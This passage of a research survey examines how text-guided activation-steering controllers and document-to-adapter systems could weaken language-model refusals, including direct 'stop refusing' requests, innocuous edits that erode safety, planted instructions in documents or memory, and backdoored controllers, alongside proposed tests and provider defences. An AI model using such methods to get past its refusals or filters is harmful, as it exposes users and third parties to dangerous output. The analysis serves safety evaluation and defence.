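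*Compliance2LoRA* shows that a controller can make a model more or less cautious on individual subjects. In the experiments, though, the operator used switches attached to nine fixed policies. The text encoder could process other sentences, including a policy rewritten to allow harmful answers, but Pathmanathan and Huang didn't test any. With a controller trained on only nine policies, the rewrite might have no effect or produce a useless adapter. If a hosted service used such a controller, the more immediate danger would be letting customers set the switches.

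### Other edits guided by language

Another approach is to train a network to describe a target model's activations, then edit the target model until the description changes. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built such a network, called a decoder, from a copy of the target model. They gave the target model prompts that began with an instruction, such as to take on a persona, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about that instruction. The decoder learned to answer the questions using the target model's activations.

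To steer with the decoder, a user writes a question about the target model's behaviour and the answer they want the decoder to give. For activations h, question q and desired answer a, the error is:

L = −log p_decoder(a | h, q)

The software can trace this error back through the decoder and reduce it by adjusting the target model's computation. Pan and colleagues used this method to make answers less stereotyped and to change their sentiment. They also extended it to draw out harmful capabilities that the target model doesn't normally show.

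This is evidence that a plain-language description can guide a change that exposes dangerous behaviour. It is less informative about HyperSteer or UniSteer, which turn a sentence directly into an edit. LatentQA has to search for an edit that makes the decoder give the desired answer, which requires full access to both networks. A user with that much access could remove refusals by fine-tuning instead. The search could also find activations that produce the desired answer from the decoder without changing the target model's behaviour, so evaluators have to judge success from the text the target model writes.

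A model can also be trained to follow new concepts without a separate controller. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains a single adapter, with the same weights for every concept, that helps a model express whatever concept appears in its prompt. The model was trained on pairs of answers to prefer the one that expressed the concept, and could then follow concepts that weren't in its training data.

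On AxBench concepts held out of training, the larger Gemma scored 1.52 with the adapter and 1.24 with ordinary prompting. An adapter that makes a model follow concepts more closely might also make it more likely to follow harmful ones, though these scores don't measure that. A filter on the target model's prompt could still catch a harmful concept, because the concept is part of that prompt, but it would miss a steering prompt that goes only to a separate controller.

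### Asking a controller to stop refusals

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use steering to get around a model's safety mechanisms, and they recommend audits and human oversight. Shi and colleagues warn that UniSteer could amplify deception and harmful personas. But in the experiments above, no one explicitly told a controller to stop its target model from refusing and then counted how many harmful requests the model answered. This test would be fairly easy to run with existing controllers and test sets.

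Such a test would need a controller with good evidence that it follows new steering prompts, such as HyperSteer or FLAS trained on about 16,000 concepts. It should also include UniSteer, whose training data covers refusal. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to train all three for the same target model. They could also train two versions of each controller, one with only harmless concepts and one with added examples of refusal and personas. If only the second version weakened refusals, developers could reduce the risk by leaving such examples out of the training data.

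The steering prompts should include many differently worded instructions to make the model stop refusing, written before anyone sees the results. A single wording could fail because the controller produced the wrong edit for it, or succeed by luck. Researchers should report both the average success rate across wordings and the rate for the most effective one, since an attacker can keep trying until one works. They would need to select the most effective wording on one set of harmful requests and measure its success rate on another. Otherwise, noise in the measurements would make that wording look more effective than it is.

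The experiment would need several comparisons to identify what causes any loss of refusals:

| Comparison | What it would help determine |
|---|---|
| No edit | How many harmful requests the target model answers anyway |
| The same words in the target model's prompt | Whether the controller adds anything to ordinary prompting |
| A fixed edit against the refusal direction | How close the controller comes to an edit made for the purpose |
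| Random vectors of the same length | Whether general disruption explains the result |
| Unrelated steering prompts | Whether words about refusal matter |
| A request for more refusals | Whether the edit follows the meaning of the steering prompt |

For a hosted service, the most important comparison is between the controller and prompting, because a customer can already type instructions to the target model. Suppose the target model answers 4% of harmful requests without an edit, 6% when its own prompt tells it not to refuse, and 30% when the controller gets the same instruction. The controller would add 24 percentage points over prompting. If prompting also reached 30%, the controller would add little, unless it got past a filter on the target model's prompt.

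For someone with the model's weights, the fixed edit is the better comparison. A controller that matched it would save its user the work of collecting examples and computing a direction, but wouldn't give them a more powerful attack. A weaker controller could still appeal to someone who lacked the skill to make a fixed edit.

Researchers should choose each method's steering strength on a separate set of requests. The same nominal strength can produce very different edits in different methods, so they should compare methods at strengths that give similarly coherent and relevant answers to harmless questions. They should also publish results for the whole range of strengths, because increasing the strength can turn refusals into gibberish before it produces useful harmful answers.

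JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a study would need about 435 requests per condition if the conditions used different requests, and fewer if they used the same ones, as in SteerScope. The requests should cover subjects not used to choose the steering strength, and should come in both plain and disguised forms, since steering and disguises can reinforce each other. Adding harmless requests would show whether the model had stopped refusing only harmful ones or had stopped refusing altogether.

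The judge should sort answers into at least four groups: refusals, coherent harmful answers, answers that avoid the request, and incoherent text. Only coherent harmful answers should count as successful attacks. People should check a sample without knowing which method produced each answer. Answers should be long enough to show whether the model provides the harmful content, and SteerScope's limit of 150 tokens is often too low for that.

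If the requests to stop refusing had no effect, the researchers would need to rule out a faulty controller. They could ask it to make answers shorter or more formal, which also changes how the model behaves rather than what it talks about. If those requests worked, the failure on refusal would be meaningful, at least for that controller and target model. If they also failed, the controller might be bad at following requests about behaviour, and a better-trained one could give a different result.

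## Harmful edits from innocent-looking or untrusted text

Telling a controller to stop refusals is the most obvious misuse, but there are others. A steering prompt can sound harmless and still produce an edit that weakens refusals, or it can contain text that an outsider planted. If someone corrupted the controller during its training, even a well-intentioned request could produce a harmful edit. The table lists the access each route requires and the extent of the evidence for it.

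| Input | Access needed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | Hosted or open-weights | Demonstrated on a controller for harmful personas, only argued for refusals |
| Harmless-sounding request whose edit weakens refusals | Hosted or open-weights | Demonstrated on close analogues (fixed vectors and trained adapters) |
| Text planted by an outsider | Outsider | Demonstrated on an analogue (agents that store notes as text), only argued for controllers |
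| Controller corrupted in training | Influence over the training data or the published file | Demonstrated on a close analogue (single adapters) |

### The words and the edit

A provider's simplest defence is to read each steering prompt and reject the harmful ones. But the prompt doesn't contain everything that determines the harm. If s is the steering prompt and x is the user prompt, the target model draws its answer y from:

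p(y | x; h + αΔ(s, x))

A filter on steering prompts checks only the steering prompt s, but the harm depends on the edit Δ, its strength α and the user prompt x. In HyperSteer, Δ itself changes with x, so the filter would have to predict the edit for every harmful request that might come later. Interpreting s more accurately wouldn't solve this, because s doesn't contain the missing information.

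Ordinary prompting has a second safeguard because the target model processes the instruction and can refuse it. When a separate controller processes the instruction instead, the target model receives only the resulting edit.

In one controller, the meaning of the text hardly mattered. In *SKILL2STEER*, Li and Chen (2026) trained a network to read a skill document (a short text that tells an agent how to do a type of task) and produce an activation edit for every layer of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on factual questions that the agent could answer with a search tool. The agent answered 46.6% of the simpler questions correctly with the right document and 47.9% with a document for a different kind of task. It answered 40.5% correctly without an edit, and 37.3% and 40.2% with random edits of the same length.

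The controller had therefore learned a useful edit that even an unrelated document could trigger. The edit made the agent search before answering and cut its average output per step from 2,238 characters to 45. In the main comparison, the controller raised the score by 9.6 points, while putting the right document in the prompt raised it by 1.9. Most of the improvement must have come from the controller's training, which included about 8,500 examples of expert behaviour. Someone reading only the document couldn't have predicted that improvement.

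Li and Chen didn't measure refusals, and a model can do well on all their test questions with much the same habit. HyperSteer and FLAS can express hundreds of concepts, so their edits must depend far more on what the steering prompt says. For them, the more likely problem is an edit that has the requested effect and some other effect as well.

In Li and Chen's experiments, edits at a quarter or half of the trained strength barely changed the agent's behavior, while at one and a half times the trained strength the agent broke down. A provider that tested such an edit at half strength would therefore learn very little about its effect at the trained strength.

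### Openly harmful requests

A controller turns an openly harmful request into an edit that changes the model's output, just as it does with any other request. UniSteer's "evil" persona shows that this works for a harmful trait. A word filter is most likely to catch this kind of request because the customer's intention is visible.

HyperSteer's controller may not refuse harmful requests, even though it starts as a copy of a chat model that has had refusal training and could have inherited some reluctance. Refusal training changes which words a model is likely to write, and this controller doesn't write any. The loss that Sun and colleagues used also doesn't reward it for declining a request.

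A controller can work without starting from the chat model's weights, in which case it doesn't inherit that model's refusals. In a small test, a HyperSteer controller that started from random weights scored 0.582 on unseen concepts, compared with 0.623 for one that started from the chat model.

A controller copied from a chat model may still detect harmful requests, but that alone doesn't make it refuse them. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on 300 harmful examples each. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the classifiers scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the fine-tuned models answered 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. HyperSteer's training is much milder, but it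 also doesn't teach the controller to act on any harm it detects.

A controller can refuse a request by outputting an edit of zero. *UnHype* (2026) suggests that a network can learn to do this. It describes a hypernetwork for image generators that writes adapters to remove unwanted concepts, and that outputs an adapter close to zero when the concept is safe. A developer could train a steering controller to do the opposite and output an edit of zero when the steering prompt is harmful. This would help with openly harmful requests, but a prompt that sounds harmless would still produce an edit, even if that edit is harmful.

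To find out whether controllers inherit refusals, researchers could train three copies of a controller on the same data, one starting from a chat model, one from its base version and one from random weights. Each copy would receive harmful and harmless steering prompts on similar subjects. If refusals carry over, the copy that started from the chat model should change the target model less than the other two when the prompt is harmful, but about as much when it is harmless. The researchers would have to measure the change in the target model's answers, because a small edit to the activations can do more damage than a large one if it points in a worse direction.

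### Harmless data and lost refusals

A harmless-sounding request could weaken refusals by accident, or a customer could try many such requests and keep one that works. If one in a hundred of these requests weakened refusals noticeably, a customer who tried 200 at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. None of them would contain words that a filter is meant to block.

Fine-tuning has a longer record of this kind of accident than steering does. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened their refusals. Harmful training data did more damage, but a customer could still make a model less safe without meaning to.

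A more recent experiment is closer to what a controller does, because it used small add-ons and left the target model's weights unchanged. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) wanted to make models safer by training adapters and activation edits on stories and advice that illustrate ethical principles. To check that the principles mattered, they also trained controls on about 18,000 similar documents about careful work, drawn from a handbook with no content about values. Neither set of documents included harmful requests, disguised or otherwise.

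The "careful work" versions made Qwen3.5-4B less resistant to disguised harmful requests at every prompt length tested, and sharply reduced its refusals of harmless requests. Lowet and Kurzeja then subtracted the careful-work edits from the ethical ones. In attacks spread over several turns, the ethical versions alone had raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted versions raised it by about 30. This is indirect evidence that the two kinds of training shared something that weakened refusals. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

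Their trained activation edits were at right angles to the simple refusal direction, so a provider that checked only for overlap with that direction would have found nothing wrong.

Even very small weight updates can make models answer more harmful requests. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) updated seven models on only the harmful request they were about to respond to. The average share of requests answered at least once in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17%, although it barely changed for the two largest models.

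The analogy with fine-tuning is closest during the controller's own training. HyperSteer's training examples all reward helpful answers. Ordinary instruction data is one-sided in the same way, which may be part of why fine-tuning on it erodes refusals.

The analogy with fine-tuning is weaker once the controller is in use. Fine-tuning can move the weights over many steps, wherever the training data pushes them, while a trained controller produces each edit in one pass and only within the range it has learned. HyperSteer's edit is a single vector at one layer, so it has much less room to change behaviour than an adapter in every layer. These differences suggest that a given harmless request is less likely to do damage through a controller than through fine-tuning. However, a controller makes a new edit for every request, so a developer can't test every edit before release the way they can test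 a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore shows that refusals are easy to disturb, but its failure rates can't be used to estimate how often controllers fail.

### Documents that become adapters

An outsider's text can reach a controller in several ways. In Doc-to-LoRA, it could be part of a document that someone asks the system to absorb. In vSFT, an agent might read the text on a web page during a failed attempt, and the text could then influence the feedback that becomes the next adapter.

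*Don't Retrain, Remix* (Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino, 2026) presents WebMix, in which one agent explores an unfamiliar website and writes a short manual. A network then uses the manual to choose an adapter for the agent that will do the work. Whoever wrote the website's text therefore has some influence, through the manual, over which adapter is chosen before that second agent starts.

Weakening a model's refusals is more useful to an outsider when the model is an agent, because those refusals may be what stops it from following other planted instructions, such as one to send out private files. In other cases it may not help, since the outsider may have no way to send the model a request afterwards.

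LatentSkill and vSFT are meant to turn written instructions into behaviour. The effect of an instruction hidden in an otherwise factual document is less clear. As with refusals, a perfect Doc-to-LoRA copy would follow the instruction only if the target model would have followed it in the prompt. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for any system that turns documents into adapters.

The adapter is an imperfect copy of the text. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested the published controllers on questions about short passages. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.882 out of 1 with the passage in its prompt and 0.755 with the adapter. Among questions the models could answer with the passage in the prompt, 46% of the adapted models' wrong answers matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. The adapter had often stored the right facts but attached them to the wrong questions.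 A conditional instruction, such as one that applies only to a certain customer, might lose its condition in the same way and then apply to everyone or to nobody.

An adapter also affects requests unrelated to its document. A model can give little attention to an irrelevant passage in its prompt, but Doc-to-LoRA adds all the loaded documents' adapters together before the model reads the question. Derehag loaded one relevant document and 15 irrelevant ones in Gemma's early layers, and only the relevant one in the later layers. The score fell to 0.111, from 0.611 with seven irrelevant documents. Derehag measured factual answers rather than refusals, so this shows only that unrelated documents can do general damage.

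How long planted text affects the model depends on what the system does with old adapters. In vSFT, each new adapter replaces the last, and the controller reads only a limited amount of recent feedback, so any one piece eventually stops having an effect. But Wen and colleagues also merged adapters from separate tasks into a permanent one, which improved the agent's performance on new tasks. A planted instruction in one of those adapters could become permanent too. LatentSkill stores and reuses an adapter for each skill, so deleting a bad document wouldn't remove its effect until someone also deleted the stored adapter.

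Planted text would probably be hardest to remove from a system that blends everything it reads. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes CLAM, which updates one fixed-size internal state after each user session and produces an adapter from it. Sessions don't have separate adapters, so an operator could not undo a bad session by deleting its adapter. The operator would have to restore an earlier copy of the state or rebuild it from the remaining sessions.

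Tests of agents that store their memory as text show that planted instructions can outlast the session in which the agent read them. *MemHarmBench* (2026) traces planted rules from an agent's first exposure into its saved memory and then into later work, including after several unrelated sessions. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), models with a tool for saving facts stored planted text in 40% to 100% of trials. Storing the text didn't always lead to harm, and in one set of ten runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked data only once.

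An agent with text memory has to decide what to save, so it can decline to save planted text, whereas Doc-to-LoRA converts any document it receives into an adapter. An operator can also read a text memory and delete a suspicious line, but can't read an adapter. However, the conversion is imperfect, so planted text may not survive it. The text-memory results therefore show that this attack route is realistic, but not how often it would succeed with adapters.

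Developers have some reason to build such systems for user memories, even though memories of past conversations can include material the user pasted from elsewhere. Derehag, who works at the memory company MidBrain, found that a model using an adapter made from a user's consolidated memories answered 39.1% of questions about user preferences correctly, compared with 39.0% when it read the same memories as text. But the adapter saved only a modest number of tokens in that test, so the commercial case is still weak. Other systems update weights directly from users' messages, without a document-reading controller. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) examines the security risks when those updates persist through a conversation.

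### Controllers corrupted in training

An attacker can corrupt a controller by influencing its training data or the file that others download, without writing a steering prompt. When a user later types an ordinary request, the controller adds a harmful component to the edit. The corruption could affect every edit, or only those for steering prompts that contain a particular phrase.

A single backdoored adapter is a close analogue of a corrupted controller. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter hidden behaviour, and notes that people often download shared adapters without checking them properly. A corrupted controller could be worse because it writes many adapters, but nobody seems to have demonstrated one.

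LatentSkill's training data shows where such an attack could enter and where it might fail. The skill documents for the first training stage came from GitHub, where anyone can publish. But in that stage the controller only learns to make the target model reproduce or complete each document, so a malicious document would mainly teach it to make the model reproduce that document. The second stage uses 737 records of work by an OpenAI model to teach the controller how the agent should act. Corrupting those records would be a more direct way to change behaviour, but an outsider would find them harder to reach.

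Screening the training data by subject wouldn't be enough. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on three sets of harmful examples, the set with no particular connection to code weakened its refusals of malicious coding requests the most. After training on that set, the model answered 92% to 98% of the requests on three tests.

A developer could instead inspect what the controller produces. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) calculated 20 numbers from each adapter's weights and used them to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, with 100% accuracy on unseen examples from three model families. This avoids judging an edit by the text that prompted it. But a controller that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would produce clean adapters the rest of the time, so the provider would have to check every adapter it generates.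 The detector would also need testing on adapters written by a controller, because their weights may differ from those of fine-tuned adapters.

### Controllers with a narrow range

A defender could argue that a controller trained only on narrow, harmless concepts may be unable to produce an edit that suppresses refusals, because its training never required such an edit and may not have taught it how to make one. SKILL2STEER gives this some support, since its controller makes much the same edit whatever text it receives, which makes the edit hard to control with clever wording.

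The range of possible edits makes a large difference. Suppose a controller can combine k independent directions in a space of d dimensions, and that those directions are random with respect to the refusal direction. The best edit it can make then has a cosine to the refusal direction of about:

√(k/d)

The larger Gemma-2 has 3,584 dimensions. With 20 directions available, the best edit of length 10 would change the projection onto the refusal direction by about 0.75, half of the 1.5 that the harmful request in the earlier toy example needed to cross the threshold. With about 80 directions, the best edit would reach 1.5. HyperSteer and FLAS learned from about 16,000 concepts and probably have far more than 80 directions available. An attacker would still have to find words that produce the right combination.

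The calculation also assumes that harmless directions are random, but many aren't. In another test by Xiong and colleagues, steering meant only to produce JSON output cut Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 70%. Lowet and Kurzeja's careful-work edits also had a harmless purpose. Narrow training may therefore stop customers from getting weaker refusals by asking for them, but do little to prevent edits from weakening refusals by accident.

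The reply is most convincing when the developer restricts the edits themselves. WebMix doesn't write new adapters. It mixes a small set of existing ones, choosing a weight c_k for each adapter, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. If adapter k changes the target model's refusal score by δ_k, and effects simply add, the mixture changes it by:

c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + … + c_Kδ_K

This is an average, so it can't be worse than the most harmful single adapter. A developer could test each adapter once to get a rough limit on the harm a malicious website could cause. Effects in a real network don't simply add, so the developer would also need to test some mixtures.

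A controller limited to a short list of tested edits can still be useful. On unfamiliar types of website, WebMix succeeded on about 8 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative Ishmam and colleagues tested. But WebMix only has to adapt an agent to new websites, and its existing adapters may already contain most of what that requires. HyperSteer and FLAS are useful because they can respond to descriptions nobody planned for, so the same limit would make them much safer but remove most of the reason to use them.

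## Who can use such controllers today, and what restricts them

Restricting a controller's edits helps only if users can't remove the restriction, and whether they can depends on where the controller runs. By late 2026, researchers had released several controllers that run on a user's own computer. Hosted services mostly offered simpler steering, in which the user picks a fixed direction instead of describing a behaviour.

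### Released controllers

FLAS is easy to run. Its developers have published trained weights for both Gemma-2 models, along with a small app where the user types the steering prompt. The smaller version needs about 5 GB of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer has, and the larger one needs about 18 GB. The app downloads the controller when it first starts and then works offline, so no provider sees the requests. FLAS versions also exist for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B.

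Few people seem to use these controllers so far. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, showed nine downloads of the Qwen3-8B version of FLAS in one month of 2026. That figure doesn't include other versions or any copies people got elsewhere.

HyperSteer's code is in Stanford NLP's *axbench*, a public repository that also provides training data and a demonstration script. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists its licence as Apache 2.0. Text-to-LoRA has the same licence, and Doc-to-LoRA has the MIT licence. Doc-to-LoRA has attracted a lot of attention for its age, with Ecosyste.ms recording 727 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 89 copies of the repository about three months after it appeared. Pathmanathan and Huang have also published the code for Compliance2LoRA.

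Apache 2.0 and MIT both let anyone use, change and share the software for any purpose, as long as they keep the legal notices. The target model's licence can add restrictions. To use FLAS with Gemma-2, a user has to log in to Hugging Face and accept Google's licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. Qwen3-8B is under Apache 2.0, so its users don't have to agree to those restrictions. With either model, the software doesn't check what the user does next.

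Anthropic has released something close to a controller too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together. One describes a target model's activation in words, and the other, R, turns a description back into an activation. Someone who edits the description can steer with the difference between the two reconstructions:

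Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and added Δ to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

The effect on the rhyme is small, but it shows that text can guide an activation edit in a frontier model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they don't have access to its activations, and the trained networks Anthropic released are for open-weight models.

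### Hosted services

FLAS has a free public demo where anyone can type a steering prompt for the smaller Gemma-2 and set the steering strength, up to twice the highest used in training. The demo page lists no rules of its own and doesn't mention screening or logging, though its host, Hugging Face, has general terms for users. The demo is a real example of a hosted controller, but it adds little access because anyone can download both the controller and Gemma-2.

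Neuronpedia, a research platform, offers larger-scale steering without a general-purpose controller. Its *Introduction* describes its tools as free and usable without a graphics card, and Neuronpedia was still announcing new ones on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026. According to its guide, *Steering*, users search for SAE features by description, choose some and set their strengths. The site then shows the steered reply next to the normal one. Users who sign in can also upload their own vectors, which could include one that weakens refusals.

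The guide mentions no screening of prompts or replies. It sets a limit of 240 steering requests an hour, which protects a shared service from overload but does little to prevent misuse. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 240 independent attempts would have a 91% chance of getting at least one.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use and abuse of other users but has no specific rule about harmful text from a model. Neuronpedia saves steering results, mainly to avoid computing them again, and keeps them private unless the user shares a link. Staff could presumably search these records after an incident, but linking them to a person could be hard because the policy suggests that privacy-minded users sign up with a throwaway GitHub account.

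Goodfire came closer to selling a controller. Its Ember service had a mode called Auto Steer, in which the user typed a short prompt and Goodfire's software found suitable features and strengths for steering Llama 3.3 70B. However, in a February 2026 update to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire said, without giving a reason, that it had deprecated its demo and API.

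Goodfire now offers steering as one of several services to customers who sign an order form under its *Master Services Agreement*. The *Silico Terms of Use* list prompts, instructions, tool calls and outputs among the data that Goodfire's Silico platform may capture. Staff could reconstruct most misuse from these records if Goodfire keeps them and someone reviews them.

Rules and logging terms like these are stated policies. A safeguard counts as a tested control only if someone has tried to get past it and measured how often they succeeded. No such measurement seems to be public for any hosted steering service. Korznikov and colleagues came closest, reporting examples of harmful text from Goodfire's service but no failure rate for its safeguards.

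OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer ordinary customers a way to read or edit activations in their main closed models. Customers send prompts and receive replies, and where these companies sell fine-tuning, they keep the resulting weights on their own servers. A customer who downloads a controller therefore can't apply it to these models, which protects them more reliably than a usage rule could. In 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version steered to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge, but Anthropic had chosen the edit.

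Adapters are easier to deploy than activation edits because many hosting companies already support them. In 2025, Together AI and Fireworks AI let customers upload adapters made elsewhere for certain open-weight models. Customers could generate an adapter on their own computer with a controller such as Text-to-LoRA and upload only the result. The host would never see the steering prompt, so it would have to check the adapter or the model's replies. People also share finished adapters on Hugging Face, which listed 1,862 for Qwen3-8B alone. These included the one from FLAS, which the site classes as an adapter although it edits activations.

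### The dispute over added risk

People who doubt that controllers add much risk can point out that anyone with a model's weights can already remove its refusals cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, on a single GPU and for less than $200 per model. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. A year later, Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by deleting the refusal direction, which requires no fine-tuning.

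Most people don't need to do even that, because others share the results. One user's list on Hugging Face in 2026 included three "uncensored" versions of recent Gemma and Qwen models, with about 57,000, 89,000 and 139,000 downloads. Featherless' *Model Releases* (2025) lists similar models on a service that runs them for customers, including a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their names include "abliterated" or "heretic", common labels for models whose refusals somebody has removed.

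These figures cover only three popular modified models, and they count downloads, not people or cases of misuse. Many users just want fewer needless refusals. Even so, the figures are thousands of times higher than the nine downloads for FLAS. A modified model also suits an attacker better in some ways, because it runs in ordinary software with no extra delay, whereas FLAS slows generation and tends to make answers less relevant.

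The first concern about controllers is that using them may take little skill or data. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* described an earlier form of steering as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents adapters generated from text as a way for end users to customise models without the usual technical work. This ease of use would also help people with bad intentions.

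This argument is weak if the person only wants to remove refusals, since downloading a modified model also takes no data and little skill. It is stronger for behaviour that no one has already built into a downloadable model. For example, a scammer could ask a controller for a flattering persona for one victim and an intimidating one for the next, without finding a separate model for each. Prompting can also do much of this, so the controller would matter mainly when the target model doesn't follow such prompts.

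The worry is most serious for hosted models that users couldn't run themselves. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes steering Kimi K2 Thinking in real time, partway through its reasoning. Moonshot has released that model's weights, but it has about a trillion parameters, too many for a home computer. If a provider attached a controller to a model of that size, or to a closed one, customers would gain a kind of access they couldn't get by downloading a small modified model. Harmful answers from a more capable model would probably also be more useful.

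The two sides are therefore largely arguing about different settings. The doubters have the better evidence for small open-weight models. Concern about large hosted models is reasonable but hypothetical, because no major provider of closed models is known to offer customers a controller.

An experiment with human volunteers could measure the added risk directly. Researchers would first train a model to refuse some harmless stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about an invented chemical. They would then give one randomly chosen group every tool that is already available, including modified copies of the model, and give the other group the same tools plus a controller. The result would be:

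added risk = P(success | existing tools and controller) − P(success | existing tools)

An answer would count as a success if it were correct and complete, and the researchers would also record the time and money each person spent. For the hosted setting, they would repeat the experiment with the provider's text interface as the only existing tool and the same filters for both groups. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 65% would take about 170 people per group. If the difference between the groups were close to zero with open weights but large in the hosted test, it would make sense to release controllers for open-weight models and restrict them on hosted ones.

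### Controls on access

A provider that wants to offer a controller can limit who uses it, what they can ask for and how strong the edits are. It can also check and record what happens. Each control has a cost:

| Control | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Hosted setting | Staff time, and fewer customers |
| Fixed menu of concepts | Hosted and outsider settings | No free-text requests |
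| Cap on steering strength | Hosted and outsider settings | Weaker intended effects |
| Re-testing refusals | Hosted and outsider settings | Computing time and delay |
| Separation between customers | Hosted setting | Less reuse of saved computation |
| Audit logs | Hosted and outsider settings | Storage and lost privacy |

Vetting mainly deters people who want to stay anonymous, because a company that requires a signed order form knows who its customers are, unlike a site that accepts throwaway accounts. But vetting can't prevent accidents, such as an honest customer asking for tidier JSON and getting weaker refusals, as happened with the vectors that Xiong and colleagues tested. An honest customer's system can also pass an outsider's text to the controller.

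A fixed menu, like WebMix's small set of adapters, lets the provider test every item in advance and also limits what planted text can do. But the menu has to be short, especially if customers can combine items. Compliance2LoRA's nine policies, for example, already give 512 combinations.

The choice of test requests also affects how safe a model appears. When Pathmanathan and Huang switched off the relevant policy on their smaller model, it gave safe answers to 83.9% of the harmful requests in one test set but 67.0% in another. The second set may be harder, but a provider that tested with only the first would have underestimated how often the model gave harmful answers.

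A strength cap might take little away from users. For FLAS, a provider could set the cap at the single strength that Jin and colleagues used for their main results. Concept expression kept rising up to twice that strength, but fluency fell, so users would mostly lose the least fluent edits.

The number on a slider isn't the size of the edit, however. On a service that accepts uploaded vectors, someone can upload a longer vector and get a larger edit at the same setting. A provider would do better to limit how far the edited activation h′ can move from the original activation h:

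‖h′ − h‖ ≤ c‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and c is the largest relative change the provider allows. This cap still leaves some risk, because Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusals with edits that barely affected the model's general abilities. A cap low enough to rule out all such edits might leave the controller too weak to be useful.

Re-testing refusals comes closest to measuring the risk directly. When a customer submits a steering prompt, the provider applies it while sending the target model a set of harmful requests, and approves it only if the model still refuses them. If the model gives no harmful answers to n independent requests, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to similar requests is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 requests and 1% for 300.

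How much computation re-testing adds depends on how often customers change their steering prompts. If a customer uses an edit 10,000 times, 300 test requests add 3% to the number of replies the model has to generate. If the edit is used only once, the model has to generate 301 replies instead of one. Re-testing is therefore practical for a company that sets a tone for its customer-service bot, but hardly practical for an agent whose controller makes a new edit at every step.

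A persistent customer could also pass the test by luck. An edit that makes the model give harmful answers to 3% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing a 100-request test, so a customer who submitted 100 such edits could expect about five approvals. The provider could limit failed submissions and re-test approved edits on new requests. It should also keep the test requests secret, because an edit can weaken refusals on some subjects but not others.

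Forecasting side effects might reduce testing. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering affects 67 behaviours in three open-weight models, and introduces a method that predicts which side effects will be largest and whether each will strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a provider can't predict a new vector's side effects just by comparing it with known ones. Often, steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, but steering towards the second suppressed the first. A provider could use forecasts to decide which edits to test first or most thoroughly, but the final decision should still depend on the model's answers.

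Keeping customers' requests separate protects them from one another's edits. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and when two prompts begin with the same text, the server may reuse saved computation from the first prompt for the second. If the first request was steered, the second customer could receive part of that edit. The provider can label saved results with the edit that produced them, but then customers with different edits can't share them. Adapters and memories also need to be kept separate. Separation doesn't stop a customer from requesting a harmful edit for their own use.

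Audit logs help the provider find out what went wrong and who else it affected. A useful entry would record the steering prompt, the user prompt, the steering strength, the reply and the controller version, since the same steering prompt may produce a different edit after retraining. If an outsider could have planted text, the log should also identify the source document so that staff can find other edits made from it.

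Some controllers produce edits that take little storage. A HyperSteer vector for the larger Gemma-2 has 3,584 numbers, or about 7 KB at two bytes each. FLAS makes a separate shift for every token, so the edits for a 500-token exchange would take about 3.6 MB. With FLAS, it would be more practical to save the inputs and recompute the edit when somebody needs to inspect it. Either way, the log will contain private conversations, which the provider has to protect.

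None of these controls restricts a person who has the weights of both the controller and the target model, because the provider's software enforces them and someone running their own copy can leave that software out. Anyone can also host a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model, where the public site's request limit doesn't apply. Files that a provider has already released also remain usable after it closes its service. Goodfire has deprecated its steering API, but it had already published its feature dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face, and people who downloaded them can still use them to steer those models.

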